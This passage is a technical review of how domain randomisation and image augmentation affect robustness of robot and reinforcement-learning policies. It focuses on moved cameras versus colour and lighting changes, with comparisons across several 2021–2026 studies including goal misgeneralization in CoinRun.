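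Engineers sometimes exploit this cancellation. In *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a hand-designed controller that finds the gripper and the target in the same depth-camera image and steers by the displacement between them. An error in the assumed camera position does not affect this displacement. An error in the assumed camera rotation turns the computed direction by the same angle, but the resulting position error is proportional to the distance left to travel. If the camera is 10 degrees off, the error is about 5 cm when the target is 30 cm away and less than 1 cm when it is 5 cm away. A policy that steers the same way could therefore also tolerate a modest camera rotation, provided it keeps observing and correcting as it moves.

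The agents without joint readings are a partial test of the illustration. They had to find both the arm and the ball in the image, so they could have steered by the distance between them. But they mostly failed when the camera was moved, so they don't seem to have learned to do this reliably. Their failure also counts against the simplest version of the explanation. If they had used the same fixed formula to convert the gripper's pixels and the ball's pixels, the two errors would have cancelled. They must have learned something tied more closely to particular places in the image.

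The network's design may be one reason. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so it can detect a ball equally well anywhere in the image. The fully connected layer after it has a separate weight for each location, so what it learns about a gripper and a ball in one pair of places does not automatically apply when both shift sideways by the same amount. If the camera views the scene at an angle, moving it also changes the distances between objects in the image, so subtracting one object's position from another's no longer cancels the shift exactly.

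A policy would therefore have more to learn if the camera varied in training than if the colours did. It can ignore colour, but to cope with a moving camera it has to steer by relative positions or work out where the camera is, which it can do using other cues that stay constant. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, trained policies by imitation on images from many camera positions. When the robot always stood in the same place relative to the table and floor, the policies often used the static background to infer the camera's position. When the researchers also varied the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor, a standard policy did worse on all six simulated tasks. Giving the policy the camera's position raised success from 33.6% to 60.6% for lifting an object, but only from 28.7% to 29.7% for rolling a ball.

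Joint readings can become a shortcut in the same way. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that hiding these readings from several imitation-trained policies sharply reduced their success, but retraining on images alone recovered much of the loss. They then trained a policy that also had to estimate the positions and orientations of the gripper and relevant objects relative to the camera. Across four real-robot tasks, it succeeded 68.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a policy that had only copied demonstrations filmed from a fixed view. Their method also adds multi-view augmentation, so the gain may not come from the pose estimates alone.

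### Inside the trained networks

Dai and colleagues also examined what the networks' filters respond to, by adjusting an image step by step to make a filter's output as strong as possible. In agents trained with fixed colours, the filters were simpler and more colourful, and many second-layer filters in the Fetch agents responded to red. In agents trained with random colours, the first layer contained more edge detectors, and some patterns in the second layer resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green.

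They supported this with a measure of how regular each filter's pattern is, called power spectral entropy. It is highest when the pattern's energy is spread evenly over all spatial frequencies, as in a random pattern. Across all forty agents, training with random colours was associated with lower entropy, especially in the first layer, and with larger weights in the second. All this suggests that these agents detect the ball's outline better. But moving the camera disrupts how later layers turn the ball's location into a movement, and better detection by the filters does not determine how those layers do this.

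The pictures can also be misleading. One first-layer filter in a Jaco agent produced an almost black image, as if it did nothing, but removing it lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect a network's output. Dai and colleagues made theirs by covering a small circle of the image, recording how much the output changed, and repeating this across the image. They first blurred the circle, but some agents mistook the blur for the target, so the researchers instead filled it with the matching part of an average image. In these maps, the Fetch agents trained with fixed colours responded to the distractors, while those trained with random colours mostly did not.

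The maps did not always match performance. Among Fetch agents trained with random colours, the map showed a response to the red cube only for agents with joint readings, but the cube did more harm to agents without them. Among Jaco agents trained with fixed colours, the map showed a strong response to the cube for agents without joint readings and almost none for agents with them, but the cube harmed both groups about equally.

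The evidence also conflicts on how agents locate their own arm. For the Fetch agent trained with random colours and given joint readings, the map showed no response to the gripper, and Dai and colleagues conclude that randomisation had removed the agent's need to see itself. But agents of this type almost always failed when the arm was invisible. Either the map missed a dependence on the arm, or the invisible arm disrupted the network in some other way. The Jaco agents with random colours and joint readings are a clearer case because they coped with an invisible arm. They resemble the first policy in the illustration, and they too usually failed once the camera had moved.

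Dai and colleagues also tested whether the agents used their memory layer. They fixed its contents at their average values from normal operation and reran the agents in the default scene.

| Agents | Fixed colours: normal → constant memory | Random colours: normal → constant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, no joint readings | 1.000 → 0.988 | 0.983 → 0.658 |
| Fetch, joint readings | 1.000 → 0.990 | 0.997 → 0.838 |
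| Jaco, no joint readings | 0.995 → 0.919 | 0.650 → 0.422 |
| Jaco, joint readings | 0.995 → 0.943 | 0.991 → 0.746 |

The agents trained with random colours relied on memory far more, but the test cannot show what they used it for. They may have combined several images to find the ball more reliably, which would have been useful when the colours changed at every timestep. Memory can help a policy infer unknown physics, and it could also help a policy work out where its camera is from how the gripper moves in the image after each action. But an agent gains nothing by learning this if the camera never moves.

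### Two ways to fail

The most informative measurement for the camera problem is entanglement, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, use to describe how thoroughly groups of points mix. For b points x₁ to x_b with group labels y₁ to y_b, it is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

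The fraction is the probability that a randomly picked neighbour of a point belongs to the same group as that point, when nearby points are much more likely to be picked than distant ones. The temperature T sets how quickly the chance of being picked falls with distance. If the groups lie far apart, the probability is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. The score rises as the groups overlap more.

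Dai and colleagues recorded the activity in each layer under each test condition, reduced it to two dimensions, and grouped it by condition.

| Agents | First layer, fixed colours | First layer, random colours | Memory layer, fixed colours | Memory layer, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, no joint readings | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Fetch, joint readings | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
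| Jaco, no joint readings | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Jaco, joint readings | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.37 |

In the memory layer, the last one measured, the score for Jaco with joint readings rose from 0.66 to 1.37, so the typical probability of picking a neighbour from the same test condition fell from about 52% to 25%. The paper takes the higher scores as evidence that randomisation makes agents largely insensitive to irrelevant visual changes.

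That reading works for distractors, because the correct action stays the same and the network's activity should too. But when the camera moves, the same place in the image corresponds to a different place on the table, so an agent that treats the image as normal will reach for the wrong spot. The score does not separate these cases, because it pools all the test conditions.

Dai and colleagues also plotted the activity of Jaco agents with joint readings, and the plots show which conditions overlap with normal images. For the agents trained with random colours, they can be set beside the success rates:

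| Test | Position relative to normal images in the plots | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | Overlaps | 0.970 |
| Reflective floor | Overlaps | 0.946 |
| Moved camera | Overlaps | 0.356 |
| Noise | Apart | 0.896 |
| Dim light | Apart | 0.442 |

The agents did badly in two of these tests, dim light and a moved camera. The plots differ between the two, which suggests two kinds of failure, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. Dim light produces activity unlike anything from normal operation, and the later layers may respond poorly to it. When the camera has moved, the activity looks normal, but the agent needs to act differently.

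The evidence for this is only suggestive. The network's activity on noisy images also stood apart, yet the agents still succeeded on those images nearly 90% of the time, so unfamiliar activity need not lead to failure. Reducing a network's activity to two dimensions can also hide differences that affect its output. Dai and colleagues did not report where the arm went after the camera moved, which would be the most direct check.

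If the inference is right, it matters for detecting failures. Frosst and colleagues show that unfamiliar inputs to an image classifier can be identified because, in the network's hidden layers, they have fewer neighbours than usual from the predicted class. A similar check on a robot might detect that the lights had gone out but miss that the camera had been knocked sideways.

### A coin that never moves

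The second kind of failure is easier to see in a video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The 100,000 training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but they had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

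An agent's score alone can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), many coins lay on the agent's way, and a baseline agent collected the moved coin in 55.50% of levels. A standard trained agent collected it in 59.13%, but this small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

A little variation in the coin's position changed what the agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere.

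Other tasks needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese somewhere in a region at the top right, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried domain randomisation in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels. In two of them, agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough to prevent this in the third. None of these experiments moved a camera, so they do not show how many training episodes with a different viewpoint the robot arms would have needed.

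When two cues work equally well in training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent uses. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. The fixed-colour robot arms had a similar bias towards red.

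Large robot models trained by imitation still behave like the CoinRun agents. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always closed it where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

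In π0.5, the attention linked to the object's name followed the object to its new place, so the model had the object's location but usually acted on something else. The instruction can affect the movement through the image or by a direct route that bypasses it. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the image route cut this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, so tests in those scenes alone would not have revealed its reliance on the direct route.

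## Does protection ever carry over to changes that were never randomised?

Protection sometimes carries over, mostly between changes that affect a network in similar ways. An agent isn't rewarded for ignoring something that never varies in training, but it may learn to ignore it anyway, as most of Dai's agents did with noise and reflections. In later experiments, training on one kind of visual change usually helped little with a very different kind. The main exception is a 2026 study of robot policies trained by imitation, in which adding new colours and materials to the training videos greatly improved success when the camera moved.

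### Evidence from image classification

Researchers in image classification studied this question before it came up in robotics. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck. Each network learned from scratch on images with one type of distortion. It then beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much the same to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at chance (about 6%) on uniform noise.

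Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a rule that predicts which training changes help with which distortions. They took nine simple ways to alter an image, five geometric and four that change colour, and trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations. They then tested these networks on 15 distortions, including noise, blur and artificial weather. To measure how close a training scheme came to a distortion, they used

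$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[f(c)\right]\right\rVert, \qquad f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(t(x)) - h(x)\right]$$

Here h(x) is the activity that image x produces in the last hidden layer of a reference network, so f(t) is the average effect of an alteration t on that activity. A is a large sample of alterations from the training scheme, and c is a random instance of the test distortion. The distance d is small if even one sampled training alteration affects the network in nearly the same way as the test distortion does on average. For 12 of the 15 distortions, schemes with a smaller distance tended to have lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

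The formula uses the closest alteration rather than the average because even rare examples can be enough to protect against a distortion. When the researchers trained on a mix of two distortions, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

Changes from different categories can be similar in this sense. Geometric alterations helped with motion blur, which was absent from training, while colour alterations did not. The training method overlays several altered copies of an image, and copies shifted sideways look like a blur. When Mintun and colleagues chose new distortions to be unlike the standard ones, methods designed for robustness did much worse, though some still beat ordinary training. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) nevertheless describes altering training images as a dominant approach to this problem.

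Similarity could also explain the results for Dai's agents. Colours and textures that change at every timestep may affect a network somewhat like noise or reflections, but they do not shift the whole scene. This is a guess, because Dai and colleagues did not measure how similarly these changes affect their networks. Classification is also an imperfect guide to control, because a robot has to reach to a different place when the ball moves, whereas a classifier should give the same answer wherever the dog is in the picture.

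### Colour and position in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning researchers add visual variety by altering images after the simulator renders them. This is called data augmentation, and it only approximates domain randomisation. For example, shifting an image sideways moves every object by the same number of pixels, while moving the camera sideways shifts near objects more than distant ones.

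*A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) divides image alterations into photometric ones, which change appearance, and geometric ones. Its photometric alterations applied a random filter to the image or blended it with another picture. Its geometric ones shifted the 84-by-84-pixel image by up to 16 pixels or rotated it by up to 180 degrees.

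The agents learned six simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Each agent had an encoder, which turned images into a list of numbers, and two networks that used this list. The actor chose actions, and the critic predicted how much reward would follow them. Only the critic's errors adjusted the encoder, so one part of the agent could be given altered images while another was not. The scores below are average rewards per episode, out of a maximum of 1,000. All the augmented agents trained with both kinds of alteration.

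| Method | Actor trained on altered images? | Critic and encoder trained on altered images? | Geometric tests | Photometric tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | No | No | 184 | 322 |
| SVEA | No | Yes | 232 | 527 |
| SADA, actor only | Yes | No | 655 | 432 |
| SADA | Yes | Yes | 690 | 658 |

SVEA improved photometric scores a lot but geometric scores only slightly, even though its encoder and critic had trained on rotated and shifted images. Training only the actor on altered images produced a very large geometric gain and a smaller photometric one. The encoder thus seems to provide much of the protection against colour changes, while protection against displacement depends mainly on the actor.

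Almuzairee and colleagues attribute this to how convolutional encoders work. An encoder can learn to give the same output for a red floor and a blue one, so the colour change doesn't affect the actor. But when the image shifts, the encoder's output shifts too, and the actor has to learn to handle the shifted output. They say that the output cannot become invariant to such changes. That claim is too strong for convolutional networks in general, because averaging over all positions would remove most of the effect of a shift, although it would also discard the position information that a robot needs.

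If this explanation is right, training with random colours mostly makes the encoder ignore colour and doesn't train the actor on displaced scenes. That would be a second reason why random colours don't help when the camera moves. The first is that training doesn't penalise the agent for relying on a fixed camera.

Training on small image shifts may not protect agents against larger ones. Every method in the table, including DrQ, shifted all its training images by a few pixels. In a separate test on five simulated robot-arm tasks, DrQ succeeded at most 3% of the time when the images shifted further. Agents trained with SADA on larger shifts succeeded 59% to 75% of the time.

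The researchers also trained some agents on photometric alterations alone and others on geometric alterations alone, but they report results only for the kind of alteration each agent was trained on. Testing the photometric agents on rotated and shifted images would have shown directly whether protection carries over.

### Seven distractions and a rotated camera

*VIGOR* uses the test procedure of the *RL-ViGen* (2023) benchmark to compare its own method with eight others. The agents train on clean scenes, though several methods augment the images. On the six control tasks, the tests then vary one of seven things:

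- the agent's colour
- the background colour
- a video playing in the background
- the camera's position
- the light's position
- the light's colour
- a light that circles the agent.

Four robot-arm tasks use scenes that combine several changes.

The VIGOR method learns a model that predicts how an encoded scene will change after each action, and it plans a few steps ahead with this model. If a strange background distorts the encoding, the error can grow from one predicted step to the next. To prevent this, the method slides every training image by up to four pixels and alters half of them more strongly. It then penalises the difference between the model's prediction and the encoding of the next image, which it has only slid:

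$$L = \left\lVert D(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}^{\text{slid}} \right\rVert^2$$

D is the prediction model, z_t is the encoding of the current image (which may be strongly altered), and a_t is the action. A second penalty keeps the encoding of a strongly altered image close to the encoding of the same image when it is only shifted.

The standard strong alteration is random-overlay, which blends the image half and half with an unrelated photograph. An alternative, random-conv, passes the image through a filter with random weights. This mostly changes colours and fine texture and leaves the layout unchanged.

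VIGOR had the highest average return on both the control tasks (777.6, against 752.0 for the next best method) and the arm tasks (131.8 against 91.8). It came first or close to first on all seven distractions except background video. TD-MPC2, the algorithm it builds on, had normalised scores of only about 0.32 for harder changes in background colour, 0.32 for light colour and 0.05 for background video. SimGRL, which also blends other pictures into its training images, did best on hard background videos, at about 0.79. *VIGOR* attributes that result to training on the blended images.

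Training with a single alteration can protect an agent against several others. Blending in photographs does not reproduce a circling light or a recoloured agent, but agents trained this way performed well under both. However, these are all changes in appearance, and blending in a photograph changes colour, brightness and texture at once.

The paper also claims that its method's robustness does not depend on which augmentation it uses. On three control tasks, average scores stayed high with random-overlay, random-conv or a third augmentation that removes some of the image's spatial frequencies. In a separate test, removing the two penalties reduced returns to 76% of the full method's on two control tasks and to 33% on two arm tasks.

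But the breakdown by distraction doesn't fit this claim well. With random-conv, the method did well when the background, light or agent changed colour, but its score dropped sharply with background videos. The paper concludes that random-overlay gives stronger robustness. An average over all seven distractions can hide this weakness, since three of them are simple colour changes. The penalties may raise robustness overall while the augmentation still influences which changes the agent can handle. The underlying algorithm matters too. Another algorithm, DreamerV3, scored higher on hard background videos than the main version did when given the same augmentations and similar penalties.

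*VIGOR* says random-conv fails on shifts that involve "spatial or contextual variations". A background video is an appearance change, because it doesn't alter the agent's position in the image. Failure on background videos therefore shows that training on random colours can fail to protect against other appearance changes, but not whether it protects against moved cameras.

The camera tests are harder to interpret. The method performed fairly well when the camera's position changed slightly, but it had already been trained on images shifted by small amounts. This result is therefore poor evidence that colour variation helps with camera changes.

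Every method scored lower when the camera was rotated, a change that none of the training included. The camera could turn by up to 27 degrees about each of three axes in the easier version and 72 degrees in the harder one, and its distance also changed. In another version it kept drifting during the episode. In some pole-balancing scenes the agent was completely out of view, so no policy could have relied on the image. The results show that protection did not extend to large rotations, but not whether it would extend to a small one, such as five degrees.

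### New colours and a moved camera

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *ReShoot*. They used a video generator to redraw recorded demonstrations of robot tasks with different colours, materials and backgrounds. The generator received the outlines from each recorded frame and a description of the scene with one feature changed. The robot's recorded actions stayed the same. For example, a recording of a black bowl could become a video of a red metal bowl, with a new instruction to match.

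The recorded set had 1,693 demonstrations from LIBERO, a group of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the researchers added 1,000 redrawn ones. They trained one policy on recorded data, one on redrawn data and one on an equal mixture of the two, all for the same number of updates. All three policies learned by imitation and started from OpenVLA, a large model already trained on robot demonstrations from many laboratories.

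On the standard tasks, the recorded-only policy succeeded 96.9% of the time and the mixed policy 96.5%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scene, camera, light or instruction, the mixed policy did better, with 85.5% against 82.3%. The researchers ran 2,395 of these altered episodes, one attempt each. The gains varied widely:

| Change in the test | Did the redrawing target it? | Difference in success, mixed minus recorded |
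|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | No | +22.5 points |
| Sensor noise | No | +12.1 points |
| Background texture | Yes | +7 points |
| Lighting | Partly, through words in the descriptions | No improvement |
| Instruction wording | Yes, when the description changed | Largest drop |

The overall gain of 3.2 points corresponds to about 77 more successes in 2,395 episodes. Texture changes made up roughly a third of the episodes, so they account for about 56 of the extra successes, and all the other changes together added only about 20. Either few episodes changed the camera, or losses under other changes cancelled much of the camera gain.

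Kim and colleagues suggest that training a policy on the same movement with many appearances makes it rely less on superficial cues and more on the structure of the scene. This would help with any change that preserves that structure, which in their view includes camera shifts and noise.

This explanation has two difficulties. A moved camera changes where objects appear in the image, so ignoring colour is not enough. A change in lighting leaves every object where it was, so under this explanation the lighting tests should improve. The paper suggests that lighting words in a description may not change the light in the generated video very much. That may be right, but camera tests improved the most even though the redrawing did not target the camera at all. Another possibility is that the recorded-only policy already handled lighting well and had little room to improve.

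The study's real-robot tests do not settle whether protection carries over to changes that were never randomised. Adding redrawn videos raised success with recoloured objects from 0 to 9 out of 21 attempts on one robot and from 0 to 19 out of 40 on another. But the redrawing had introduced new object colours, and these tests did not move the camera.

### Other explanations for the camera result

The generator may have varied positions by accident. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the outlines of objects and the gripper can drift from where they were in the recording. They found a correlation between outlines in the redrawn and recorded frames of 0.80 for the outside camera and 0.70 for the wrist camera, compared with 0.96 between consecutive recorded frames. Some of the mismatch may come from new textures, which add or remove edges without moving anything. But if objects did shift slightly,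 the policy was trained on some geometric changes, and its success with a moved camera would not be clear evidence that protection carries over from colour changes.

Pretraining could also have contributed. OpenVLA's earlier training included many camera positions, so it may have started with some ability to handle a new viewpoint. Pretraining alone cannot explain the gap between the three policies, because they all started from the same model. But fine-tuning on recordings with a fixed outside camera could have weakened that ability, and the more varied redrawn images could have preserved more of it. Consistent with this, the policy trained only on redrawn videos beat the recorded-only policy when the camera changed, even though it succeeded on just 64.3% of the LIBERO-Plus episodes overall.

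A simpler possibility is that the mixed policy overfitted less. It trained on each recorded moment less than half as often as the recorded-only policy did, because redrawn videos took up half of its training. A fair comparison would train both policies on each recorded moment equally often.

The policies also had a second camera on the robot's wrist. Redrawing changed the outside view more than the wrist view (an average of 81 versus 47 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255). This could have led the mixed policy to rely more on the wrist camera, which would help if the test moved only the outside one. The policy could then succeed without learning to interpret a new viewpoint.

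The use of imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning seems unlikely to explain the result by itself. Jiang, Liu and colleagues also used imitation learning to train policies with varied surroundings, and those policies did much worse when the target shifted in the wrist camera's image. However, that test shifted the view closest to the gripper, so it may have been harder than moving an outside camera.

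### When to expect it, and how to find out

Protection is most likely to carry over when the new change affects the network much like something in training did and the correct response stays the same. For example, training with random textures may protect against noise, and training with blended photographs may protect against coloured light. Moving the camera usually meets neither condition. A policy may still cope if it has another reliable view, or if earlier training taught it to handle different viewpoints and later training has not erased that ability.

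LIBERO would allow a fairly clean test of the camera result, because it is a simulator. Researchers could replay the recorded movements with random textures and colours while keeping every object at exactly the same place in the image. They could train one policy on these videos, one on ReShoot's, and one on recordings with simple random colour changes, using the recorded frames equally often in each case. Kim and colleagues left out the simple colour changes because they considered them too narrow a comparison, but here they would show whether the generator is needed at all. The test should move the outside camera by several different amounts. The explanations make different predictions:

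| If the camera gain comes from | Then it should |
|---|---|
| Varied appearance | Remain when the simulator supplies the new textures |
| Drifting outlines | Appear with ReShoot's videos but not the simulator's |
| Pretraining | Disappear in a network trained from scratch |
| Less repetition of recorded frames | Disappear when a recorded-only policy sees each frame equally often |
| The wrist camera | Disappear when that view is covered in training and testing |

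More than one of these could be true. A policy trained from scratch might also fail at the tasks altogether, so it would first have to do well with the camera in its usual place.

In reinforcement learning, a test would take less work, because Almuzairee and colleagues have already trained agents on photometric changes alone and built a set of rotated and shifted scenes. Running those agents on those scenes, with DrQ as the baseline, would show how much training on colour variation helps with rotation and shifts.

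## Which visual properties are most worth randomising?

Training against one kind of visual change rarely protects against a very different kind, so anyone using domain randomisation has to choose which properties to vary. In a comparison of five parameters on a real robot, small variations in table height and camera position helped much more than variations in lighting, background or clutter. For a walking humanoid, however, lighting mattered a great deal and the camera hardly at all. These results are compatible because the benefit of randomising a property depends on how much it differs in the tests and how precisely the task depends on it. Training with many camera positions helps when the camera moves, but ordinary policies trained this way still do much worse than they would with a fixed camera.

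### Five parameters on a real robot

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulator with different parameters randomised, then ran them on a real two-armed robot. The study included more than 10,000 real trials. Its five tasks were pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls, and picking up two bottles, one with each arm. The policies were versions of OpenVLA trained by imitation on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and they received images of the table from a single camera.

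The researchers varied five parameters, drawing new values at the start of each episode:

- background: the textures of the wall and table, from a library of 11,000
- lighting: the colour, type, brightness and position of the lights
- distractors: irrelevant objects on the table, from a set of 731
- camera position: up to 1 cm from its usual place
- table height: up to 3 cm higher or lower than usual.

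These are the average success rates over the five tasks. The simulated tests changed each of the five properties in turn.

| Randomised in training | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

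The order is the same in both columns, but the small differences mean little. The 1.2-point gain from distractors on the real robot could easily be chance, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

Table height is only partly a visual property. Raising the table shifts the objects in the image, but it also changes the demonstrations, because the arm has to stop higher up. A policy trained at a single height can memorise how far down to reach, whereas one trained at varying heights has to infer this distance from the image.

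The gains overlap. The five separate improvements add up to about 48 percentage points, but randomising everything at once gained only 31. Randomising table height, camera position and background gave 34.2%, most of the way to the full result. Replacing background with lighting gave 30.8%, and replacing it with distractors gave 28.4%, barely above table height alone.

Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Randomising table height raised success at pressing the bell from 2.7% to 36.9%. On the task with two bottles, randomising camera position worked slightly better than randomising table height (16.2% against 15.4%). Success on the hammer task was only 11.5% even with all five parameters randomised.

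### Why a centimetre might matter

In the real tests, Jin and colleagues changed the table surface, lighting, clutter and objects. They did not deliberately move the camera or adjust the table's height, even though randomising these two parameters had helped most. The reverse happened in ReShoot, where new colours and materials helped most when the camera moved. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between what a policy sees and how it moves.

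There may be a simpler reason. A real camera and table never match the simulator exactly, and any mismatch would have affected every trial, while an unfamiliar tablecloth affected only some. Suppose the camera looks down at the table at an angle θ below the horizontal, and the table is higher than the policy assumes by h. The policy then places each object too far from the camera by

$$e = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

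A table 1 cm too high makes objects seem 1 cm too far away at 45 degrees and 1.7 cm too far away at 30 degrees. The arm also aims 1 cm too low. Errors of this size could easily spoil an attempt to press the top of a bell. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not report how closely the real camera and table matched the simulated ones, but the results for each test condition fit it well. The next table pools the trials from all five tasks, and the cup task counts double because it had twice as many trials.

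| Randomised in training | Usual scene | New table surface | New lighting | Clutter | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Background | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Camera position | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% | 22% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% | 29% |
| All five | 51% | 38% | 45% | 25% | 41% |

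Policies trained without randomisation succeeded in only 14 of 120 trials in the usual scene, which had a white table, normal lighting, familiar objects and no clutter. New textures or lighting therefore did not cause most of their failures. Varying the table height raised the number of successes to 50 of 120.

The appearance parameters instead seemed to help policies cope with particular changes to the scene. On new table surfaces, policies trained with random backgrounds kept 73% of their usual success rate, compared with 49% for those trained with a varying camera and 48% for those trained with no randomisation. In clutter, policies trained with distractors kept 67% of their usual success rate, compared with 29% to 37% for policies trained with any other single parameter. The distractor-trained policies succeeded in only 16 of 120 usual trials and 32 of 360 cluttered ones. These counts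 are small, but they suggest that distractor training did protect against clutter, and that it hardly moved the average because these policies usually failed anyway.

### Once per episode or in every frame

Jin and colleagues also compared drawing new values once per episode with drawing them in every frame. They did this only for the camera, background and lighting, because changing the table's height halfway through a movement could make the task impossible.

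| Parameter | New value each episode | New value each frame |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

They argue that constant change stops a policy from overfitting to a static scene. The benefit may instead come from greater variety. With 100 demonstrations, a policy sees 100 camera positions if the camera changes once per episode. The tasks take between 85 and 313 steps on average, so changing the camera in every frame gives roughly 8,500 to 31,000 positions from the same demonstrations. If variety is the cause, the advantage should shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. That could also explain why the choice made little difference in Dai and colleagues' per-episode check, since their agents trained for hundreds of thousands of episodes.

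These policies act on the current image alone, so flicker between frames cannot disrupt them. A camera that jumps in every frame might harm a policy with memory more, because the policy could no longer infer the camera's position from a series of images.

### Adding reinforcement learning

All the results so far come from imitation. Jin and colleagues then took a slightly different version of the model, trained it on the same kind of demonstrations, and continued by reinforcement learning in the simulator. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt i receives a score

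$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of the eight succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely, with a limit on the size of each update much like the one in PPO.

| Training | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no randomisation | 18.4% | 5.6% |
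| Then reinforcement learning, no randomisation | 53.4% | 33.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning with randomisation | 70.8% | 42.8% |

Reinforcement learning in a simulator without randomisation did nearly as well on the real robot as imitation with all five parameters randomised (37.8%). Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. But it also gave the policies far more practice than 100 demonstrations could, including practice at recovering from their own mistakes. That could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

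Randomisation added another 9.4 points. The gain was between 8 and 12 points in every real test condition, including the usual scene, where success rose from 46% to 57%. Here too, randomisation seems to have helped with the general mismatch between simulator and robot as much as with any particular visual change. The researchers did not switch individual parameters on and off during reinforcement learning, so their ranking applies only to imitation learning.

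### A robot that needs lighting more

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, reached a very different ranking with a humanoid robot that has a head-mounted camera. They scanned rooms with a phone, turned the scans into 3D scenes, generated robot movements inside them and rendered what the camera would see. They used imitation learning to train a policy based on π0.5 to predict the next second of body movement, which a separate controller carried out.

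To compare types of randomisation, they had the robot walk in a simulated lab while both the lighting and the camera varied:

| Randomised in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Lighting | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

The camera was randomised over at least as wide a range as in the study of robot arms, with shifts of up to 2 cm, rotations of up to 3 degrees and focal length changes of up to 2%. But walking to an object requires much less precision than pressing a bell. The robot succeeds if it stops within 50 cm of the target without hitting it, and a 3-degree camera rotation causes an error of about 16 cm for a target 3 metres away. The robot also keeps looking as it walks, so it can correct its course. Its head moves constantly, so the training images already contain many viewpoints even without camera randomisation.

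The policy trained only with varied lighting had never seen a misplaced camera, but it came within 3 points of the policy trained with varied lighting and camera positions. Errors in the camera's position therefore did little harm in this test, so randomising it could help only a little. The result might differ for picking up boxes, which takes more precision, but the researchers compared the four versions only on walking. They also take the drop from 90% to 41% as evidence that visual variation matters for transfer to the real robot, although they measured the drop in simulation.

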